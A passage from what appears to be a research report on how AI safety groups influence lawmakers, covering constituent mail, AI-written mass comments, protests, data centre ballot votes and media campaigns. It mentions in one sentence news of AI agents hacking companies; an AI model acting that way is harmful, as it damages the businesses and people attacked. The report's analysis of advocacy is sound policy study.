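Congressional offices also get far more mail. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that each member received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013 and perhaps receives 3,000 now. New Hampshire legislators represent about 3,000 people each, so three emails amounted to one per thousand constituents. A House district has about 760,000 people, so the same rate would take 760 emails. Matching the Michigan rate of 22 calls for about 90,000 people would take around 185 calls per House member, or 80,000 across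 the chamber.

Even that might not help in committee, where most bills fail. Both experiments measured votes, and nobody has tested whether calls persuade a committee chair to schedule a hearing. A state bill in Nebraska, where each legislator represents about 40,000 people and chairs cannot withhold hearings, would be much closer to the experiments' conditions.

*Writing Your Representatives* used the two experiments to estimate how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. Its model multiplies the change in votes per message by the number of legislators and the chance that a small shift would reverse the result. The median estimate was 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress, where the 90% range was 810,000 to 17 million. The estimate for Congress was scaled up for population and doubled because federal bills get more attention. The median cost, counting volunteers'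 time as money, was $440,000 in Michigan and $58 million in Congress.

The Michigan results give some reason to doubt the model's assumption that every message has the same effect. The model's 17,000 messages would be about 115 for each Michigan legislator, well above the 65 calls that Bergan and Cole tested. According to the post, nobody could guarantee a result by sending millions of messages, and the model applies only to campaigns of normal size. The model is most useful as a rough comparison, and suggests that a small group's messages will have much more effect in a state legislature than in Congress.

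### ControlAI's emails and meetings

Andrea reports that more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to US and UK lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026. That is about five messages per person, partly because an American can write to two senators and a representative at once.

About 150,000 of the messages must have gone to American lawmakers. If all went to Congress, each member received about 280 over 14 months, or about five of the perhaps 3,000 messages a member receives each week. Sending all 280 in the week before a vote would make them much more noticeable. But ControlAI's form letter expresses general concern about AI and doesn't ask for a vote on a particular bill. This keeps it outside the US tax definition of grassroots lobbying, but means staff can't count it as support for any bill.

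The British results are easier to measure. lgonza credits the 10,000 UK emails with about 5 to 10 signatures on ControlAI's statement, or one per 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two held, which made a briefing roughly 500 to 1,000 times as productive as an email, though it also took far more work.

Sending a ready-made letter takes about two minutes, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. At that rate, supporters spent between 33 and 67 hours on the emails behind one signature. That is about four to nine working days, similar to the seven that ControlAI's lobbyists spent. But ControlAI paid only for the lobbyists' time and for building and running the mailing list and email tool. If it already has the list for other reasons, another round of emails costs it little.

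The estimate of 5 to 10 signatures could be too high, since some of those lawmakers might have signed after a briefing anyway. It could also be too low, since other MPs may have agreed to a meeting because constituents had written, in which case the emails contributed to signatures that lgonza attributes to briefings.

Friends of the Earth's Big Ask relied much more heavily on letters. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and 412 MPs signed its motion, or one MP for every 485 people who wrote. This rate looks better than ControlAI's partly because it credits the letters with every signature, including those that lobbyists or other groups won. Greenpeace's Climate Vote shows that many people who support a campaign don't contact politicians. It collected many pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates.

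### Volunteers in lawmakers' offices

A constituent who asks for a meeting has an advantage over a lobbyist from elsewhere. In an exercise Magee describes, 69 congressional schedulers and senior staff filled a mock diary and gave priority to constituents, but not to people linked to political action committees, which donate to campaigns. But in the field experiment on real meeting requests, constituents who were donors did much better than those who weren't.

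PauseAI US has asked its newsletter readers to contact Congress about a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. The group is best known for protests, but it has also held its own meetings with policymakers, though these don't show whether any lawmaker changed position.

Volunteers need some training, because a constituent who can't answer an aide's follow-up question may do little for the cause. Much of the training material already exists. *Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026), which draws on resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, provides a four-page briefing to leave with the office and a one-page crib sheet for the volunteer. The briefing contains expert warnings, polling, examples of AI systems misbehaving and policy proposals. The crib sheet outlines a 30-minute meeting and includes replies to common objections, advice from more than 140 congressional briefings and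 the request to make at the end.

Getting people to turn up is harder than printing the briefing. In another of Han's experiments, 1.4% of members who received a standard phone call came to the next event, compared with 11% of those whose call mentioned their past involvement and asked for advice on improving events. A group phoning 1,000 supporters about a lobbying day could therefore expect between 14 and 110 people, depending partly on how well it knew them.

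Volunteers can also reach lawmakers without an appointment. Staff interviewed for *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* took note of questions at town halls and local association meetings because the people asking had given up their time to come. On issues that bring in little mail, offices contact local organisations for their views. An AI group with a few well-informed members in a district could introduce them to the office before a bill comes up.

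### AI-written mail

Mail is useful to lawmakers partly because writing it takes effort. Before chatbots existed, *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017) pointed out that theories of grassroots lobbying depend on this effort and that technology had already reduced it.

Suppose 100 constituents care strongly about a bill and 2,000 care slightly. If a letter takes half an hour to write, perhaps 30 of the first group and 10 of the second will write, so three-quarters of the letters come from people who care strongly. If software writes the letter in seconds, 60 of the first group and 600 of the second might send one. The legislator's office then gets 660 letters, but only 9% come from people who care strongly, and the staff can't tell which letters those are.

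Staff already struggled to recognise AI-written mail in 2020. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about 2 percentage points less often, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Some AI-written emails contained telltale mistakes, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, but current models rarely make such mistakes. The reply rates don't show whether the emails influenced any votes.

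In Southern California, mass emails may have affected a real decision. The region's air quality board received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, and rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5 in June 2025. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". When officials contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't written, according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026). That doesn't show how many of the 20,000 were fake, or that the emails decided the vote. A board spokesperson did call the number of comments "unusually high", according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

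A campaign can gain by flooding officials' inboxes while they still trust what they read, leaving honest campaigns to deal with the suspicion afterwards. California's SB 1159 would define who counts as a member of the public so that AI-generated comments don't drown out real people, according to the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon. In *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe, an elected representative, argues that legislators who try to answer every AI-written argument will have less time for people who write in their own words.

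About half the emails reaching one British Labour MP's office now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload*, which summarises a Guardian report from November 2026. Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, had already warned that constituents' requests for help were crowding out MPs' other work. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, calls the surge "agentic flooding". Many of these emails come from people who used a chatbot to explain a real problem, so an office can't simply delete them.

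No experiment has yet measured whether lawmakers now give all mail less weight, but busier and more suspicious offices will probably rely more on evidence that is hard to automate. Phone calls may not be hard to automate for long, since AI can make them too. A group with a few hundred supporters in a district may soon gain more from getting five of them to a town hall than from getting them all to send an email.

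## Protest and movement building

Marching takes more effort than sending a ready-made email, and far fewer people have done it over AI. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people came to the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, held outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2023. By late 2026 the branch could bring hundreds to Downing Street, which is still very small for a London march.

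### The AI protests so far

PauseAI wants governments to agree on a worldwide pause and bars its members from breaking the law. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, uses civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Stop the AI Race, which Michael Trazzi organises, asks the heads of AI companies to promise a pause if all their rivals do the same.

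A former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug in Britain in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group campaigns mainly on the harm AI is already doing, and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how the technology develops.

| Date | Organiser and place | Turnout |
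|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK, London | 2 |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI, London | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, London | About 300 at the peak |
| 21 March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | Dozens, perhaps up to 200 |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI, London | Several hundred to 1,000 |
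| 5 December 2026 | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion, London | Hundreds |

These counts are rough, and the organisers' figures tend to be higher. PauseAI (2026) put the February march at more than 300 people, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Campbell (2026) reported dozens of people at the protest in March in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, while Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189. Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The September figure is from Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

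Turnout estimates for November range from "hundreds" in Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* to nearly 1,000 in CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. For 5 December, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) both reported hundreds.

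PauseAI UK estimated in a review of its own work, *One year of PauseAI UK*, that attendance at its protests was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 700 by late November, which is close to what happened. The group hopes eventually to hold a march of a million people. Growing to that size from 1,000 would take ten doublings, or until about autumn 2032. But the trend partly reflects how hard the organisers worked. The group's director, Joseph Miller, said a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been busy.

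News coverage can bring in supporters much faster than organisers can. According to Foot, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after reports that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. At most about one in twenty of these new supporters joined the November march, even if every marcher came from this group. The San Francisco rally that drew two dozen people took place during the same wave of news.

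PauseAI UK puts little effort into making more people worry about AI, because it thinks advances in AI will do that. Instead, it tries to turn existing worry into action. Early in 2026 it had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. It would like 10,000. Miller put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society at about 20% with its current staff and 50% with ten staff.

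### What the protesters have won

The whole branch costs about £100,000 a year. Its clearest results came from lobbying alongside the protests. In August 2025 it published a letter from more than 60 UK politicians criticising Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have contributed, although Google could already have planned the change.

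PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, which took place in December 2025. Miller believes three MPs used the group's notes in their speeches, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled one of its amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The branch presented a film screening in Parliament as a way to inform MPs and peers about AI legislation, but when a reader asked how many had come, Miller recalled only two MPs and one peer.

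The protests have mostly targeted companies. In September 2025, protesters outside Google DeepMind asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to a conditional pause, and in January 2026 he said he would be open to one. Stop The AI Race cites his statement in its appeal to other chief executives. Hassabis might have said the same without the protest, and he would not have to pause until every rival agreed.

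British ministers have also begun to speak more urgently about AI. On the day of a PauseAI protest at Downing Street in September, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government should "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology, which suggests she was listening more to developers than to protesters. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that the prime minister called for global safeguards ten days after the November march. He was preparing for a G20 summit in Manchester and had plenty of reasons besides the march to make that call.

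### How a protest could change a law

Protests can make an issue more prominent by attracting press coverage, and a large one signals to lawmakers that voters may punish them for doing nothing. People who come to one protest may also go on to donate, lobby or organise the next. These effects are hard to measure because protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and three colleagues, used the weather to estimate the effects of protests. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, but rain kept others at home. Using data on more than 2,700 counties, the researchers compared places that had been equally likely to get rain that day. Where it stayed dry, rallies were larger, and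 the movement later had more activists and donations. Republicans also won more votes there in the 2010 congressional elections, and the local representatives voted more conservatively. Each additional protester was associated with roughly 7 to 14 additional Republican votes, so the rallies must have affected many people who didn't attend.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. These protests also moved news coverage and speeches in Congress towards civil rights, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters started the violence, attention moved towards crime and disorder. Wasow used rainfall to estimate that the riots after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 shifted white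 voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

Both rainfall comparisons assume that the weather affected politics only by keeping people off the streets. The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has counted almost 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which could undermine that assumption. The Tea Party comparison also measures the effect of having more people at a rally that was going ahead anyway, whereas a group deciding whether to protest would need to know the effect of holding a protest at all.

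The small size of their protests is a bigger problem for AI groups. The Tea Party rallies drew about 0.14–0.26% of the US population, equivalent to roughly 100,000 to 180,000 people in Britain. PauseAI's largest march drew at most 1,000. Even if each marcher changed 7 to 14 votes, the march would shift only 11 to 22 votes on average in each of Britain's 650 constituencies, too few to worry most MPs.

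The Tea Party and the civil rights movement also had grievances that voters understood, and each had a major party ready to take up its cause. A British voter who fears superintelligence has no obvious party to vote for. An important part of what civil rights protesters achieved was showing television viewers an injustice as it happened, and a march past an AI company's offices cannot do that.

Even a small movement can gain recruits and publicity. After PauseAI trained about 60 volunteers at a London conference in June 2025, its German branch organised a petition that 150 professors signed. The Wall Street Journal, the Independent and MIT Technology Review covered a march of 300 people in February 2026, perhaps because protests about AI were still unusual.

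*The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025), a review of 50 studies by Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues, found strong evidence that climate activism shifts public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it affects voting and what politicians talk about. It found little evidence that activism leads directly to new policy, though such an effect is hard to detect. A group that wants a particular bill therefore can't assume that publicity will produce one.

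### When radical tactics help

A disruptive group may help its more moderate allies by making them look reasonable. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change, participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Giving the radical group more extreme demands didn't have this effect.

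PauseAI makes a very large demand but holds orderly marches. If the experimental results carry over to AI groups, its call for a pause won't make a law on incident reporting look more modest, but Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more respectable. However, the experiments measured what people thought just after reading a description, and they didn't include lawmakers.

There is some evidence from real protests that disruptive groups can increase support for more moderate ones. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including researchers at Social Change Lab, surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no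 randomised control group, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

Moderate groups benefit from radicals' disruption only if the public can tell the two apart. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack, but critics could still connect the suspect with the group. Wasow's results suggest that more violence would shift the discussion from AI risk to public order, so PauseAI has good reason to keep its strict rules even if other people's disruption sometimes helps it.

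### The dispute over a mass movement

Anton Leicht thinks AI safety's main political assets are the credibility of its experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation. He told Transformer that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Organisers need issues that will draw a crowd, such as child safety or data centres, and he expects those issues to push extinction risk out of any law that passes. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, also fears that a broad alliance would be overwhelmed by people who understand the subject poorly, and gave arguments about data centres' water use as an example.

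Leicht admits that his approach has a cost, a "huge epistemic gap" between the small community of insiders and everyone else, and he has no solution to it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks this leaves insiders with too little power. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, would lead people to the subject of extinction risk by "side roads", starting with their worries about their children or a nearby data centre.

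Supporters of movement building point out that gains made through access to elites have been fragile. Biden's executive order on AI didn't outlast the change of president, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act, which included testing and transparency requirements that safety advocates had wanted. The AI Act is the better example because it was already law. But Britain's AI Security Institute, also the product of insider work, has survived a change of governing party.

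Sherman's career illustrates how a spokesman's rhetoric can damage the credibility of an organisation that also briefs lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

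The London marches are a small test of whether other grievances take over. When PauseAI marched with Pull the Plug in February, speakers covered extinction, corporate power and threats to artists, and many marchers talked about data centres and water. In December, Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage but not extinction. Pull the Plug also invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ or trade union blocs, which could make it harder for a Conservative MP to support the cause.

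But PauseAI's own November march kept its demand for a pause and drew at least as many people as the joint march, and probably more. That counts against Leicht's fear that a crowd needs other grievances, and against McCoy's claim that talk of extinction wouldn't bring hundreds of people to a protest. It did in London, though only after a frightening September. A group can probably keep its message intact by organising its own events, but it gives up some control whenever it shares a platform.

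So far there is less evidence that protests have polarised the issue. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked the September protests on a conservative website, but one hostile article doesn't show what Republican voters think, and the votes on data centres that autumn are better evidence.

### The backlash against data centres

Many Americans don't want data centres, which house the computers behind AI, built near them. On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have supported the industry. The only exception was in Harwood,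 North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Nine of the 40 results came from advisory measures with no legal force.

The backlash doesn't seem to be confined to one party. Fifteen of the 20 bans and moratoriums passed in Ohio, Kansas and Florida, all of which Trump won in 2024. Individual towns can vote differently from their state, but people who fear polarisation would hardly expect this pattern.

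None of the measures dealt with testing AI models, reporting incidents or limiting superintelligence. Voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the rapid growth of AI infrastructure, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also found anger about pollution. A town can refuse a building permit but has no power over what a company does with its models. A company turned away by one Ohio town can build in another and train the same system there. Widespread bans might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but the United States has more than 19,000 cities, towns and villages, and only 20 places voted for a ban or moratorium that day.

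The anger may still reach AI law through Congress. It helped Democrats win control in November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey predicted technology executives would face many subpoenas. Subpoenas can force companies to reveal what they know about the risks, but they aren't laws, and committees could just as easily use them to ask about electricity bills.

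Bernie Sanders has done most to connect the two causes. He is a leading figure in the populist backlash against AI companies. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on extinction risk, at their institute in Berkeley, and in September he introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. If the meeting influenced the bill, private access to a politician mattered as much as public anger. The votes on the ballot measures can't have caused the bill, because they came six weeks later. Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 removes one obstacle to the bill, but Trump could still veto it.

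Leicht has so far been right that popular anger about AI leads more readily to bans on building data centres than to laws on extreme risks. But residents worried about their electricity bills would have organised without help from AI safety groups, so those groups couldn't have prevented the backlash by staying away. A group with a few staff has little hope of steering dozens of local campaigns. It could more realistically approach the legislators those campaigns helped elect, who may want to act on AI but have no bill ready.

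## Media work: coverage, advertising and message choice

An article or video can reach far more people than a march, but lawmakers can see a crowd outside Parliament and can't see who watched a video at home. Media work therefore influences lawmakers either directly, when they or their aides read an article, or through voters who notice the message, come to care more about AI and do something visible, such as writing a letter. Campaigns lose people at every step, and the step where they lose the most tends to differ between forms of media work.

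| Form | Main cost | Path to a lawmaker | Where it usually breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press relations | Staff time | Aides and voters read the story | Editors don't run it, or it leaves out the bill |
| Op-ed | An expert's time | Readers accept the argument | Few people read it |
| Open letter | Time spent recruiting signatories | Lawmakers see who is worried | Attention passes before anyone asks them to act |
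| Paid advertising | Airtime or clicks, plus production | Voters come to care more | The effect fades within days |
| Creator video | Production or a fee | Viewers join a mailing list and write | Most viewers do nothing further |
| Own newsletter | Some staff time each issue | Aides and supporters read it | Strangers don't subscribe |

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) spent about $160,000 a year per employee in early 2025. If one press officer at that cost had secured all 46 of CAIP's media appearances over nearly two years, each appearance would have cost almost $7,000.

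A small group can publish a newsletter without persuading editors, but it has to find readers. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that people avoid unfamiliar news outlets, although those who do read them are influenced about as much as by mainstream ones. A small group's newsletter is therefore best suited to people who already know the group, such as aides it has met.

### News stories and op-eds

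King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, tested whether news stories make people talk about policy. They spent nearly five years arranging the study with 48 mostly small US outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the articles to appear. They compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the two weeks.

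On average, about three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts over the week, equal to 62.7% of an average day's posts on the policy area, or 10.4% of a week's. The effect was largest on the first day and had disappeared by the sixth. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' point of view, though this may be because different people were posting, not because anyone changed their mind.

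This result is encouraging for small groups because it took only a few minor outlets. A group can copy part of the design by giving several outlets the same story on condition that they all hold it until the same day. But the researchers counted posts and didn't measure whether any legislator noticed or any bill advanced. AI also wasn't one of their 11 policy areas, and they tended to choose quiet weeks. Three more articles would probably make less difference to a subject constantly in the news.

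News can also teach people facts without changing what they want the government to do. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. They showed readers a copy of its home page containing either a true or a false story, placed among the news or in the sponsored content that anyone can buy. In the experiment on crime, 68.5% of people who saw the true news story knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. This gap of 33.3 percentage points fell only to 23.7 when the story was sponsored content. Neither version detectably changed readers' attitudes or policy preferences. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results.

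Longer arguments can change opinions. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five op-eds and found that reading one moved people's views on its subject by 10 to 20 percentage points. About half of the effect faded within ten days, but the rest lasted at least a month, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The two studies may have reached different results because the German readers saw only a headline and a few sentences, and the policy questions were only loosely connected to the stories. After the crime story, for instance, the researchers asked about facial recognition in public places.

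Coppock and his colleagues estimated that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 for each mind it changes. At that price, the roughly $4,500 that CAIP spent per congressional meeting would change 1,500 to 9,000 minds. Spread evenly across the country, that is 3 to 21 people in each House district, most of whom would never tell their representative. The estimate assumes that ordinary readers pay as much attention as study participants, and a newspaper has to accept the op-ed first.

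### How long advertising lasts

Advertisers don't have to persuade an editor, but the effects of their ads seem to fade faster. Kalla and Broockman (2021), in *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves*, carried out the first field experiment on how interest groups' television ads affect opinions on issues. They randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of ads about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. They surveyed voters while the ads were running, then one day and three days after they stopped. Voters remembered the ads, and a fact from one of them, but three of the four ads barely affected opinion, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day. The effects of candidates' ads may not last much longer. An experiment summarised in *How Campaign Ads Stimulate Political Interest* found that their effect on voting intentions was gone within a week.

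Most people already favour regulating AI, so changing opinions may be the wrong goal for AI advocacy groups. *UK Compass*, which drew on a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports overwhelming support for regulating AI more actively. The bigger problem is that few voters treat AI as a priority. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025).

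Advertising may help with this. Bergan and Risner, in *The Power of Citizen-Group Public-Policy Advertising*, found that citizen groups' ads can make an issue seem more important to some voters. That is closer to what an AI group needs, although the effect could fade as quickly as a change of opinion.

Where a group advertises matters as much as when. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, put the price of a 15-second view of a promoted YouTube video at about 3 cents. A US charity with a $1 million budget can spend at most $43,750 on grassroots lobbying, which would buy nearly 1.5 million views of an ad asking people to contact Congress. Spread across the country, that is about 3,400 views per House district, but in one committee chair's district it is almost two views per resident. A group with a small budget will therefore get the most from it by advertising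 to the voters of one or two important lawmakers just before a decision. A 30-second ad during the 2025 Super Bowl, by contrast, cost $8 million, or five years of CAIP's budget.

### Open letters and a bestseller

Open letters require little besides the time to recruit signatories. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and none did. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former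 strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The number of signatures on a letter measures how many supporters it reached, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

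Search data is a poor guide to a letter's value in lobbying. ControlAI uses the 2023 extinction statement in its briefings, so a letter can still be useful in a meeting two years later, even if the public has forgotten it. The superintelligence statement could also help with both parties in Congress, since a lobbyist can mention Bannon's signature to Republicans and Rice's to Democrats.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the argument to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller in autumn 2025, and Soares toured to promote it. Transformer describes this as a sharp change for a circle that had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Sales are a measure of the book's reach, though some buyers will already have agreed with it. The book may have helped most by making Yudkowsky and Soares better known to politicians such as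 Bernie Sanders, who met them before introducing his bill to ban superintelligence.

### Videos by online creators

According to Andrea, ControlAI's work led to 18 media publications between December 2024 and January 2026. ControlAI also collaborated on 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total, though many of those subscribers won't have watched. These figures measure output and potential reach, not changes in people's views. By ControlAI's count, about 30,000 people contacted lawmakers through its online tools. Even if the videos had brought in all of them, they would equal only about 0.15% of the subscriber total.

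Abramovitch and Chen compared the value for money of AI safety videos. They estimated that good YouTube channels produce 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted" viewer-minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 ordinary minutes for promoted YouTube videos or a Super Bowl ad. They adjusted for quality by multiplying viewing time by scores for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message and how much the scorer agrees with it, so the two figures aren't in the same units.

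The difference is smaller without these scores. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make YouTube videos about AI safety, had about 31.6 million minutes of viewing for an estimated $1 million. That is about 32 minutes per dollar, or four times the rate for ads, whereas the adjusted figures make good channels look twenty to forty times better than ads. The estimates also change a lot with their inputs. One creator said the viewing time for their short videos was wrong by a factor of ten and also disputed the costs. With the creator's numbers, the score rose from 18 to 389.

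Production costs are useful to a group planning a budget. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on one video for its channel AI in Context, more than half of it on staff time. The channel AI Species cost about $200,000 for all its videos, including the value of its creator's time. ControlAI works with established creators, so it doesn't have to build an audience from nothing. More creators may become available, as the Frame Fellowship trains them for eight weeks and Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offered twenty people a paid three-month programme.

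*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. Viewing time in other countries is of little use to a group lobbying Congress. The group would learn more by giving each video its own sign-up link and counting how many viewers in the targeted districts then wrote to their representatives.

### Extinction or everyday harms

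A group also has to decide what its articles, ads and videos should be about. Money spent warning people about extinction can't be spent on a campaign about jobs, and several studies suggest that extinction is a poor topic for messages aimed at the general public.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

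This method only compares messages with one another, so even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. Participants also judged what would make them act without having to act. In a climate trial described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said they preferred gentle, polite messages, but urgent ones worked better when researchers tested ads on 350,000 people. Urgency doesn't always work, though. Levine and Kline's emails about the dangers of climate change reduced petition signatures. People may click on an alarming ad but hesitate to sign something.

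A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, published in March 2026, came closer to measuring action. Its 3,467 British participants read about different harms from AI, and more than a quarter of them went on to sign a real petition for regulation. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

Extinction motivated the public least in both tests, but the strongest motivator differed. Jobs came first in the American test and well behind the environment in the British one. *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study of 16 concerns by Travis M., ranked misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest. The countries, lists of harms and questions all differed, so a group can't assume that the top concern in one study will work elsewhere.

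Worry about a harm doesn't necessarily lead to political action. In the American focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The campaigner John Sherman told Transformer that the task is less to convince people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe. It didn't make them less concerned about immediate harms, which counters a common objection to talking about extinction.

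### Is concern about losing control falling?

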